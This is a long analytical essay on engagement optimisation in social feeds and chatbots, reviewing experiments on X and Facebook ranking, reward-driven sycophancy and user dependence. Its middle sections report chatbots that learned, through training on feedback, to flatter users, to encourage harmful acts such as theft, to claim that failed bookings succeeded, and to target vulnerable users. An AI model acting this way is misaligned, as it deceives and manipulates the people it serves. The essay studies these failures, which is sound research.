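X's algorithm favoured posts that got strong reactions. Gauthier and colleagues collected the first 100 posts that some of the participants would see in each feed. Posts in the algorithmic feed had an average of 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. The algorithmic feed also had more conservative posts (17.1 per cent, compared with 14.6), slightly more liberal posts (33.0 per cent, compared with 32.0) and far fewer posts from news organisations (11.3 per cent, compared with 26.7).

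The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi interprets the change in opinions as a by-product of ranking for engagement. In comments published in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), he argues that the algorithm promoted highly engaging political posts, which in this setting happened to be more conservative. He says the same objective could plausibly favour other politics in other settings. On this reading, X's selection of posts had a political effect without political intent.

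X's owner, Elon Musk, could also have wanted the result. He bought the company more than six months before the experiment and endorsed Trump about a year after it. Gauthier and colleagues write that the effects depend on the platform owner's preferences. However, they also cite a study of Twitter's 2016 algorithm, which already favoured right-wing content. The tilt therefore predates Musk's purchase, though he could have strengthened it or chosen to leave it alone.

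The experiment can't separate these explanations, because it compared two complete feeds. A conservative post might have ranked higher because the model predicted more replies, or because an engineer had written a rule that favoured it. News might have ranked lower because the company demoted it to keep people on the site, or because it gets fewer reactions. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to rank the same posts by predicted engagement alone and compare the result with the real feed. They would also need to know who changed the rules and why.

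Users' choices also contributed to the result. The algorithm raised the share of posts from liberal activists by about 3 percentage points, slightly more than it did for conservative activists, but users responded by following more conservative activists and not more liberal ones.

There is also no evidence of steering here. Steering would require that holding more conservative opinions made people use X more, and that the ranking algorithm learned this in training. Engagement rose, but perhaps only because people found the posts more interesting.

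### Testing one ingredient of the feed

Switching feeds changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. Facebook's chronological feed contained less incivility but more political content and more untrustworthy content. X's algorithm added posts from activists, but it also raised entertainment accounts' share of the feed from 42.4 to 51.6 per cent.

Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move posts that expressed partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes up or down within X's algorithmic feed. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) reports that affective polarisation rose when the posts moved up and fell when they moved down. Hostile posts can therefore affect how people feel about the other side, even though switching whole feeds on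 X and Facebook had no detectable effect on those feelings.

D'Ignazi and colleagues ran experiments to test how rewarding engagement changes what people read. They built a small news site that showed people ten articles about the same event, ranging from far left to far right. Each person clicked on one article and could say that they would like or share it. Their actions then changed the order in which later visitors saw the articles.

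The researchers first showed 432 people the articles in random order to learn how people behave without a ranker. Each place higher on the list made an article about 9 per cent more likely to get a click, so the top article was about twice as likely to get one as the bottom one. People also preferred articles from their own political side. After clicking, about half of those with strong left-wing or right-wing views liked or shared the article, compared with 30 to 40 per cent of everyone else.

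The main experiment had 1,534 participants and compared two ways of ranking articles. In the neutral ranking, each click gave an article one point and everyone saw the same list. In the other, a like or share added 100 extra points, and left-wing, centrist and right-wing readers had separate lists, each based only on that group's actions. One reader with strong views who liked or shared an article could therefore outweigh a hundred who only clicked on another.

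For right-wing readers, the second ranking moved far-right articles from an average position of 7.7 to 3.2, and centrist articles from 2.4 to 5.5. The left-wing list changed similarly. Clicks on the most extreme articles from a reader's own side rose by about 20 per cent on both left and right, mostly replacing clicks on centrist news. Readers with strong views pushed those articles up the list by liking them, and more moderate readers then clicked on them too.

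Participants had to click on something, and the researchers recorded their clicks rather than what they believed afterwards. The effect varied by topic. Clicks did not become significantly more extreme for climate change, and the gap between left-wing and right-wing readers did not widen for gender policies. Participants saw the separate lists and the reward for likes only in combination. When D'Ignazi and colleagues simulated each one alone, the separate lists had the stronger effect.

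### Effects on a whole debate

In the experiment by D'Ignazi and colleagues, one person's likes changed what the next person saw. The Meta and X experiments could not capture much of this effect, because they changed the feeds of only thousands of people on platforms where millions of others still had the ordinary feed.

Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, used a model to estimate what would happen if everyone's feed changed. They fitted it to the Italian debate on Twitter from 2018 to 2022, using posts by politicians and news outlets and other users' retweets. The model's first stage, exposure, determines whose posts each user sees, based on what similar users retweeted and how often each politician or outlet posts. The second stage, engagement, determines which of those posts the user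 retweets, based on whom they retweeted the month before.

Because the stages are separate, Pisani and colleagues could change the feed while leaving people's behaviour alone. They simulated a chronological feed in which users saw only politicians and outlets they had retweeted in the previous month. Retweets fell by an average of 1.5 per user per month, and users spread their attention over more sources. The debate also became less segregated, meaning politicians and outlets shared more of their audiences across groups. Segregation fell in every simulation when all users had the new feed, and in 86 per cent of simulations when only a tenth had it. It barely changed when the researchers simulated the effect of short videos that teach people to recognise misinformation.

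The structure of a debate could therefore change without any change that a survey of individuals would detect. But the model does not include opinions, and people with overlapping audiences can still dislike each other. Part of the result also follows from how the model represents the feeds, because it removes the influence of similar users, and that influence tends to keep audiences apart. Users in the model also never retweet anyone new, so it leaves out the discovery of new accounts, which is how Gauthier and colleagues think X's algorithm had its lasting effect.

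### How much does ranking matter?

The experiments' results are more consistent than they appear from the headlines. Switching the algorithm off did not detectably change opinions on Facebook, Instagram or X, and X is the only one of the three where researchers have tried switching it on. Reason quoted Joshua Tucker, who co-led the Meta project, as accepting that its results "cannot tell us what the world would have been like" without 10 to 15 years of social media.

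The experiments also measured different outcomes. Meta's researchers mostly looked for polarisation, while Gauthier and colleagues also measured whether opinions moved left or right. If everyone moved to the right by the same amount, polarisation would not increase. The shifts on X were also small, at 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations, which is about the size of the smallest effects that Nyhan and colleagues could rule out.

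The platforms also differ in how much political content they show. Political posts made up 6.9 per cent of what the median American Facebook user saw in 2020, but about half of the posts collected from X. The two teams classified posts differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Results can also go out of date. Munger notes in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that Instagram made its feed much more algorithmic in 2021, after the experiment there had ended, and that nobody can now repeat the original trial.

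Sceptics can reasonably reply that nobody has measured most of the effects these explanations describe. Several months with a very different feed left people's politics almost unchanged, as one would expect if persuasion is difficult and feeds are only one of many sources of information. Partisan conflict also has causes outside any feed. For example, X's algorithm could promote posts about the Trump investigations only because prosecutors were investigating him. Stanford GSB's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization* quotes the view that regulating social media would not be a "silver bullet" for polarisation, even if social media helped to cause it. A critical article, Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research*, grants that larger forces shape American politics but argues that platforms interact with them and create bad incentives for politicians.

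Another sceptical argument is that people choose what they see. D'Ignazi and colleagues cite a study of Facebook in which users' own choices did more than ranking to reduce their contact with opposing views. Mosleh and colleagues also show the importance of demand, finding that low-quality news got more likes even on Mastodon, which has no engagement ranker. But the experiment on X complicates this argument, because if an algorithm influences whom people follow, researchers who count those accounts as the users' own choice will underestimate the algorithm's effect.

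Even if the measured shift on X is accurate, it implies only a modest change for the country as a whole. About 21 per cent of American adults use X, according to a Pew Research Center figure cited by one of the experts at Science Media Centre Spain. If the algorithm had changed all these users' opinions as much as it changed those of the people who switched it on, and had affected nobody else, the share of all adults who found the Trump investigations unacceptable would have risen by about 1.2 percentage points. The true figure could be lower, because occasional users see less of the feed, or higher, because journalists and politicians on X pass on what they read there to people who don't use it.

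## What do chatbots learn when they are trained for approval or return visits?

When a company trains a chatbot on users' reactions, it changes what the chatbot writes, whereas a feed's ranker chooses among posts that people have already written. The training can therefore produce flattery, or a turn of phrase that pleases people, that no human author thought of.

### How a reward changes a language model

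A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words and draws from them, so it can answer the same question in different ways. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company adjusts those probabilities with reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, the company rates them using several reward signals, and training makes higher-rated replies more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

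Suppose a man asks whether he should put his savings into a candle shop. One reply lists the risks, and another calls the plan inspired. An expert scores the cautious reply 0.9 and the flattering one 0.5, while users score them 0.4 and 0.9. If the reward is the expert's score plus *w* times the users' score, the flattering reply gets the higher reward once *w* exceeds 0.8. Training can then reinforce flattery without anyone asking for it, as long as the model occasionally produces some.

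People can't rate millions of replies by hand, so engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the ratings. In a common design, it gives each reply a number *r*, and predicts that a person will prefer reply A to reply B with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A reply that the reward model scores one point higher than another has a 73 per cent chance of being preferred. If raters tend to favour replies that match their own opinions, the reward model learns to score agreement higher, and the chatbot learns to agree. Exploiting a flawed reward in this way is usually called *reward hacking*. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), larger models can be more sycophantic because they are better at inferring what the user believes, not because they know less.

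Sycophancy can therefore arise even when all the raters are paid strangers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses when bias in the preference data used for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) skews the reward and then the model's behaviour. Ratings from users add another problem, because the chatbot is talking to the person who will rate it and may have a record of what that person is like.

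### Hearts, long conversations and return visits

Users of Meta's AI assistant can put a heart on a reply. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of the assistant that differed only in how much weight the reward gave to predicted hearts. They tested each version on real users, with at least a million prompts per version.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
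|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

About one reply in a thousand gets a heart, so the 28 per cent gain amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. The helpfulness score comes from a reward model trained on experts' judgements, so it doesn't show that users found the replies less helpful. The assistant's tone became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

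The training unintentionally taught the assistant to say goodbye, because people often leave a heart as they finish a conversation. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, even to a user who was typing gibberish. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The reward for approval had pushed the assistant to end conversations, whereas a reward for keeping people talking would be expected to prolong them.

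An earlier experiment did reward keeping people talking. Chai Research runs an app in which people chat with characters that play friends, mentors or fictional figures. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) left the chatbot unchanged but had it draft four replies for each message. A small reward model scored the replies, and the app showed the user the highest-scoring one. The researchers trained three such reward models. One predicted whether the user would carry on, another whether the user would accept the reply without pressing "retry", and the third whether both would happen. They followed new users for 30 days and compared them with users whose app had no reward model.

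| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User carries on | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model aimed most directly at long conversations produced the longest ones and the smallest gain in retention. The retention gains are relative, so if 10 in 100 new users would otherwise have been active on day 30, a 30.3 per cent gain would raise that to about 13. The paper's abstract links the 30.3 per cent gain to an increase of up to 70 per cent in conversation length, but conversations grew by 16.8 per cent in the test that produced that gain.

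Avoiding retries probably increased return visits so much because people saw fewer bad replies, which would be an ordinary improvement in the product. But Irvine and colleagues measured only use of the app and ratings of its replies, so their results can't show whether the extra weeks on the app benefited anyone. Longer conversations also didn't go with higher retention in records from Zo, a Microsoft chatbot. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) found that users with the longest conversations had fewer of them, though these may simply have been different kinds of people.

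Meta has since pursued engagement on a much larger scale, for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) state this goal openly in *CharacterFlywheel*, and measured how regularly people engaged during a week (breadth) and how much they engaged if they did so at all (depth). Because engineers can't train a model directly on a weekly statistic, they used reward models based mainly on annotators' judgements of which of two replies was more engaging. They also used predictions of whether the user would answer within ten minutes or give a thumbs up to help select training examples. Of the eight versions that Meta released between August 2024 and April 2025, seven increased engagement in seven-day A/B tests, by up to 8.8 per cent in breadth and 19.4 per cent in depth.

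The exception was version 12. On prompts from users, the reward model scored its replies above those of the previous version 70.7 per cent of the time, which was unusually high. On prompts from Meta's internal testing, the figure was only 43.7 per cent. When real users got version 12, depth fell by 2.9 per cent. Training had found replies that the reward model overrated, an example of Goodhart's law. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65 per cent as a warning. They noticed the failure because it lowered engagement, which they were measuring. The same test would not have caught a habit that raised engagement at the users' expense.

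### Simulated users who reward bad behaviour

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) investigated how far a chatbot might go to get positive feedback. They used simulated users because the experiment would be hard to justify on real ones. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already gone through safety training. Other language models played the users and gave the feedback. In each round, the researchers trained the chatbot towards the conversations with the best feedback and away from those with the worst, then had the new version talk to more users.

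The experiment had four settings. In the therapy setting, users wanted to do something harmful and approved of replies that supported them, so the chatbot learned to encourage them. In a talk on the experiment, *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll (2024) gives the example of Dora, who is addicted to the lottery and thinks of stealing money for tickets. The trained chatbot helps her plan the theft and tells her that she is only borrowing against her future winnings. In the political setting, the chatbot learned to agree strongly with users' opinions, however extreme.

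In the booking setting, the chatbot tried to reserve a flight or a table, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to react badly to being told about errors, so the chatbot learned to say the booking had gone through. Sometimes it cast doubt on the trip instead, or carried on as if it had not tried to book anything.

The advice setting comes closest to steering, because the chatbot scored higher as a result of what it had led users to do. In the other settings, it mostly exploited wishes or blind spots that users already had. The simulated users in the advice setting were unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. The simulation's rules gave those who did it a good experience, and they could then rate the chatbot's later replies more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users took the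 harmful step. Williams and colleagues concede that this setup is unrealistic. They also tried conversations of up to ten steps, which should strengthen any incentive to influence people, but training became unstable and the behaviour got no worse than with one or two steps.

Most people seeking help presumably don't reward a therapist for endorsing theft. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of users, most of whom approved of sound advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to give it to them while treating everyone else properly.

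Such a small group was enough because a chatbot gets the most approval by treating the two groups differently. If 2 of 100 users approve only of encouragement and the other 98 only of sound advice, a chatbot gets 98 thumbs up by advising everyone soundly, 2 by encouraging everyone, and 100 by giving each group what it approves of. The chatbot in the experiment could tell the groups apart because it received a description of each user, and the vulnerable ones came across as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The targeting still emerged when the descriptions did not say that these users were gullible. A chatbot in real use could get similar clues from the current conversation or from stored memories of earlier ones.

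This kind of targeting is hard to detect from average scores. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed little change even when all the users had rewarded bad behaviour. When 2 per cent had, the trained chatbot scored no differently from the original.

### Why the obvious fixes fell short

Williams and colleagues first tried adding ordinary safety data to every round of training. Even when this made up 75 per cent of the training data, the chatbot in the therapy setting kept encouraging vulnerable users, while its scores on the standard tests improved. A company relying on those tests could wrongly conclude that it had solved the problem.

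The researchers then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, judge the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often reduced the harm, but no version of the filter worked well in every setting. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from claiming success but left it talking people out of booking. In Carroll's example, a user wants tickets for an international film festival, and the chatbot remarks that subtitles can be tiring and suggests trying a shorter film first. He compares filtering to whack-a-mole, because users' feedback still rewards manipulation and each filter removes only the forms it recognises.

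The filter failed for two reasons. In the booking and advice settings, it missed much of the harmful behaviour. In the therapy and political settings, it usually caught such behaviour, but the chatbot still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline conversations that remained.

The researchers also asked the trained chatbot to write out its reasoning before replying. It nearly always defended harmful replies as good for the user, sometimes while describing how it would mislead the user. A model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its reply, so this is uncertain evidence of intent in the sense that philosophers dispute. Training had not used such reasoning, so the justifications may be a by-product of the rewarded behaviour.

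These results depend on users who reward bad behaviour, and the researchers created those users for the experiment. They argue that some real people also reward it, for example because they want validation or because the harm comes after they have given a thumbs up. That seems likely, but the experiment doesn't show whether a company's training would pick up a signal from so few people among all the other things it rewards. The effect also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters, but these too date from 2024.

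Studies of newer models have tested related questions but have not repeated the experiment. *CogManip* (2026) instructed DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4 to prioritise an outcome, such as prolonging the conversation or making the user more dependent. The instructions substantially changed which manipulative strategies DeepSeek-V3.2 used. The paper suggests that stronger safety training may keep such instructions from producing effective pressure. Because these goals came from a prompt, the results don't show what either model would learn from users' feedback.

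*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examines a method that trains a model on pairs of replies, one marked as better. When other models supply the replies, their tendency to agree with users can pass to the new model even when the data seem neutral. The study did not thoroughly remove references to agreement from the data, so the content may explain part of the effect. Still, the study suggests that a company could end up with a sycophantic chatbot without training it on users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

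### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, and OpenAI said it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The candle-shop example shows how this could happen. There, *w* is the weight of the users' score relative to the expert's, so it rises if the users' score gains weight or the expert's loses it.

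Several checks failed to stop the release. OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, but none of those required for a launch measured sycophancy. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new version, which is unsurprising because its fault was being too eager to please. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable test results and released it.

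By Sunday 27 April, the company had changed its mind after seeing the model in use. That night it edited the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, expecting the change to reduce much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

This is the best-documented case of a widely used chatbot becoming more sycophantic after a company rewarded approval. But OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment, and it did not report in either of its two accounts that it had retrained the update without the thumbs signal. Han and colleagues' experiment is better evidence of cause, because their three versions differed only in the weight given to hearts.

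The first account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That could reduce flattery that people enjoy at first but later find hollow. But optimising over a longer period can also reward a system for changing its users in lasting ways, as it did with the simulated feed users of Carroll and colleagues. The effect would depend largely on whether OpenAI measures satisfaction by asking people or by counting their visits.

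### What companies say they optimise for

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) states that the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It adds that the company also checks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful, but it doesn't say that return visits form part of the training reward. Return visits are as ambiguous here as they were for Zou and colleagues' shopping feed, since people may come back because the last answer was useful or because the chatbot always takes their side.

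Advertising gives a company another reason to want return visits. When OpenAI announced its advertising plans in January 2026, it promised not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. The blogger Reece (2026) quotes the promise and doubts that it will be easy to keep once advertisements bring in money. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* says that advertisements help pay for the free and low-cost versions and do not influence answers. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, asks how users could trust the accuracy of a model trained to generate advertising revenue.

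That criticism is about answers that favour advertisers, which OpenAI rules out. But a company could keep advertisers from influencing its answers and still earn more when people use the chatbot more often. OpenAI's promise about time spent covers only part of this, because people can make many short visits. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* reports record numbers of daily and weekly users and lists "monetization" among the drivers of growth. None of this shows that OpenAI trains ChatGPT to bring people back. OpenAI's statements don't give the weights of the reward signals, so outsiders can't check whether it does.

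Meta's engineers, by contrast, say they trained their characters for engagement. The two products differ, since someone who wants a character to talk to may value a long conversation for its own sake.

### A chatbot that gains from bad news

*Sweet Little Lies* (Pahuja, Guo and Syed, 2026) uses a mathematical model to examine when an emotional support chatbot would gain by misleading people about how they feel. The paper is a work in progress and contains no data from real chatbots.

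In the model, a user is in a bad emotional state with probability *p* and otherwise in a good one. Only the chatbot can detect which. The user keeps talking only if she thinks the probability that she is in a bad state is at least *x*, and the chatbot gains whenever she stays. Its developer chooses in advance how often it tells people in each state that they are doing badly. Users know this policy and take it into account.

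If *p* is above *x*, she stays anyway and the chatbot has no reason to mislead her. If *p* is below *x*, the best policy for engagement is to tell everyone in a bad state the truth, and to tell people in a good state that they are in a bad one with probability

[*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *x*) / *x*]

With 100 users, *p* = 0.2 and *x* = 0.5, the formula gives 0.25. The chatbot tells all 20 people in a bad state that they are in one, and it tells 20 of the 80 who are fine the same thing. Anyone who hears this has an even chance of really being in a bad state, which is just enough to keep them talking. The chatbot keeps 40 people, while an honest one would keep 20. If it lied to any more users, nobody would believe it. The formula also implies that the chatbot misleads fewer people when users need more convincing.

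Pahuja and colleagues conclude that this deception leaves users no worse off, but they are comparing it with never talking to the chatbot. In their model, a user gains *x* by leaving when she is fine and 1 − *x* by staying when she isn't, so in the example each right decision is worth 0.5. Without the chatbot, all 100 users leave, and the 80 who are fine gain 40 between them. With the misleading chatbot, 20 people rightly stay and 60 rightly leave, which also makes 40. With an honest one, all 100 decide correctly and gain 50. Pahuja and colleagues treat an honest chatbot like a silent one, although under their model's rules a user who learns she is in a bad state would stay. By those rules, the deception deprives users of the entire extra 10 they would have gained from an honest chatbot.

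The paper also argues that self-knowledge protects people. If users' own impressions of how they are doing are right 80 per cent of the time, the formula's value falls to a quarter and the chatbot misleads only 5 of the 80. This assumes that its message must convince even those who feel fine, but a chatbot could choose not to try to convince them. If it told all 100 people that they were doing badly, its message would carry no information, but the 32 who already felt bad would stay, compared with 25 under the paper's policy. Self-knowledge would then protect only those who felt fine.

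The model's conditions are hard to meet, because no chatbot reads emotions perfectly and few users know their chatbot's policy. But it adds to the experiments by explaining why a chatbot that maximises engagement might be truthful most of the time, since its occasional lies work only if people have grounds to believe it.

### Designed behaviour and learned behaviour

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) finds that many users think sycophancy is a deliberate business decision to keep them engaged. Far fewer blame training on human feedback. The two explanations need different evidence, because a company can deliberately build a goal into a product, or it can reward a result and get behaviour it never asked for.

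Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, had 22 adults chat for a month with a companion chatbot called Day, without telling them that it had a goal for each conversation. Some participants felt pushed when Day kept digging into a subject. The researchers had deliberately written the goals into Day's instructions, and anyone who read those instructions could have found them. After the researchers revealed the goals, some participants felt empowered and others were disenchanted.

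Meta's engineers could not have found the stray goodbyes that way. The goodbyes came from a pattern in when people leave hearts, and the engineers found them by reading replies and counting words. Testing the effect of an instruction can also mislead. OpenAI used new instructions to reduce GPT-4o's flattery, although by its own account the flattery had come from training. The surest check is to vary the weight on one reward signal, keep everything else the same, and see whether the behaviour varies with it, as Han and colleagues did.

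Many products mix the two. Meta chose engagement as the goal for its characters, and its models learned in training which replies were engaging. Its engineers then watched for habits such as extra emojis or the phrase "I feel like", so that training would not reward the habits themselves.

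## Do people become dependent on systems built to keep them?

Dependence is reliance that a person finds hard to reduce or that displaces their own abilities or relationships. Chai's retention figures can't show whether users are dependent, because people can return out of compulsion as well as enjoyment. Researchers studying dependence have to measure something besides use.

### Heavy use, habit and addiction

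Heavy use is the easiest thing to measure, because a phone can log the minutes, but on its own it is weak evidence of dependence. A man who spends three hours a day on YouTube may be using it to learn the piano.

*Digital addiction*, a policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), gives the economists' definition of addiction, which combines habit formation with self-control problems. Habit formation means that using something today makes a person use more of it later. To detect it, researchers temporarily change how much people use something and check whether the difference lasts after the intervention ends. Playing the piano may well be habit-forming in this sense, and it may still be good for the pianist.

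Viewers have a self-control problem if they watch more than they would have chosen in advance. Researchers can look for this by comparing viewers' plans with what they do. They can also offer viewers a tool that locks the app and see whether they want it, since someone who is happy watching three hours a day has no reason to use one.

Clinicians also look for harm. The DSM-5, the manual American psychiatrists use for diagnosis, recognises gambling disorder, in which people struggle to control their gambling and continue despite harmful consequences. It does not recognise social media addiction. The World Health Organization's manual includes gaming disorder, which typically has to persist for 12 months. Chatbot addiction has no agreed definition, according to Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*. They analysed 334 Reddit entries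 about addictive chatbot use and found descriptions of familiar symptoms, such as relapse and conflict with the rest of life. Critics reply that there is too little evidence of chatbots impairing people's lives. The researchers also selected entries that were about addiction, so their sample can't show how common it is.

Many studies use questionnaires, which are cheaper than a diagnosis and easier to misinterpret. In one survey of 1,933 American adults, 41 per cent often or always had at least one experience that the researchers classed as a sign of more severe phone addiction, such as losing sleep. One such experience is far from enough to establish a disorder. For comparison, the DSM-5's criteria for internet gaming disorder require at least five of nine symptoms within a year.

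### How much social media use is unwanted?

That survey was part of a 2020 experiment, which Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) describe in full in *Digital Addiction*. They recruited about 2,000 adults through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. An app on each person's phone recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

To test for habit formation, the researchers paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour by which they cut their use over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. They still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that.

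To test for self-control problems, they let another random group set daily time limits for each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and in most cases people could not override it on the spot. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 78 per cent set limits that constrained their use and kept them through the final weeks. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks.

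Allcott and colleagues then fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that, without self-control problems, people would use the apps for 48 minutes (31 per cent) less a day. This exceeds the 22-minute reduction from the limits because overuse builds a habit that leads to more use later. As an invented example, suppose each extra minute today leads to another half a minute in the next period. An impulse worth 22 minutes a day would then grow to 22 + 11 + 5.5 + … = 44 minutes a day.

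The 31 per cent estimate depends on the model's assumptions, including how quickly habits fade, and on who took part. The participants were not representative of American adults, and weighting the sample to match the population more closely raised the estimate. The surveys also guided people through setting their limits, so the same feature would probably have less effect if a company hid it in a menu. Individual results varied widely around the average, with self-control problems adding less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent.

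Cutting back helped people a little. The payments raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because people could concentrate better. Happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety did not change significantly. The time limits had a smaller effect on the index, which could have been due to chance.

The experiment does not show how much of the overuse comes from ranking for engagement. One of the six apps was the web browser, which doesn't rank anything to keep people browsing, and people also have trouble limiting snacks and television.

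### Staying because everyone else is there

A person with perfect self-control could still be unhappy with an app she uses every day. Suppose everyone on a student's campus uses an app, and she would be $10 better off if none of them had ever heard of it. If she alone quit, she would be $60 worse off than if the campus had never had the app, and $50 worse off than if she kept using it. An economist who asked how much she would want in return for giving it up would record the app as worth $50 to her, even though she would pay $10 to make it disappear for everyone.

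*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) looked for this pattern on TikTok and Instagram, in experiments with college students whose answers had real stakes. Both platforms made the students better off by the standard measure, which takes other people's use as given, but worse off once the researchers counted the harm each platform does to people who don't use it. The researchers conclude that large shares of active users would prefer each platform not to exist.

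High use is poor evidence of benefit. Someone might spend an extra hour on a system because she values it, because she failed to stop when she meant to, or because her friends are still there. An A/B test that counts only minutes doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

People can overuse something and still gain from it, so overuse alone is not evidence of net harm. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost American social media users about $20 billion a year, or roughly $80 each. They also cite estimates that individual platforms are worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to their users. But to the extent that those larger figures take other people's use as given, they could include the value of the app to many students who would rather it did not exist.

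### A month with ChatGPT

People may also talk to chatbots instead of one another. In a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports that 2,539 people joined the trial and 981 finished it, a loss of 61 per cent.

The researchers randomly gave each person text chat, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice. They also randomly assigned personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic, which made nine groups. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence (such as distress at being apart from the chatbot) and problematic use (compulsive use with bad consequences).

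The main results come from *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The table compares each of the two voices to text, after adjusting for how long people used the chatbot. Loneliness is scored from 1 to 4, and the other two measures from 1 to 5.

| Version | Minutes a day | Loneliness | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
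| Text | 4.35 | baseline | baseline | baseline |
| Neutral voice | 5.56 | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice | 6.16 | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |

People spent the most time with the engaging voice, but after adjustment for time spent, they were slightly less dependent on it than on text. This doesn't fit the assumption that a more engaging chatbot must create more dependence. But the adjusted comparison is hard to interpret, because the voice itself affected how long people talked. If the engaging voice made people dependent by keeping them talking longer, the adjustment would hide that effect. The advantages of voice also shrank among people who used the chatbot for longer each day.

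People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use. This result drew more concern, but the researchers did not assign that time at random, because participants could talk for longer if they wished. The analysis adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but it could not adjust for everything that happened during the month. A man whose relationship ended in the second week might talk to ChatGPT more and feel lonelier, without either causing the other.

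Across all the groups, loneliness fell slightly over the month, and so did contact with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues can't rule out holidays or the time of year as the explanation.

The average participant used ChatGPT for 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, and the heaviest user for about 28. We can therefore learn little from the trial about people who talk to a chatbot for hours. Phang and colleagues also ran automated classifiers on conversations from about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Most of these users rarely or never showed signs of emotional use, but a few showed them in more than half of their conversations. An average over all users could easily hide these few, much as the standard tests failed to detect the chatbot that misled 2 per cent of its simulated users.

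### A year with Character.AI

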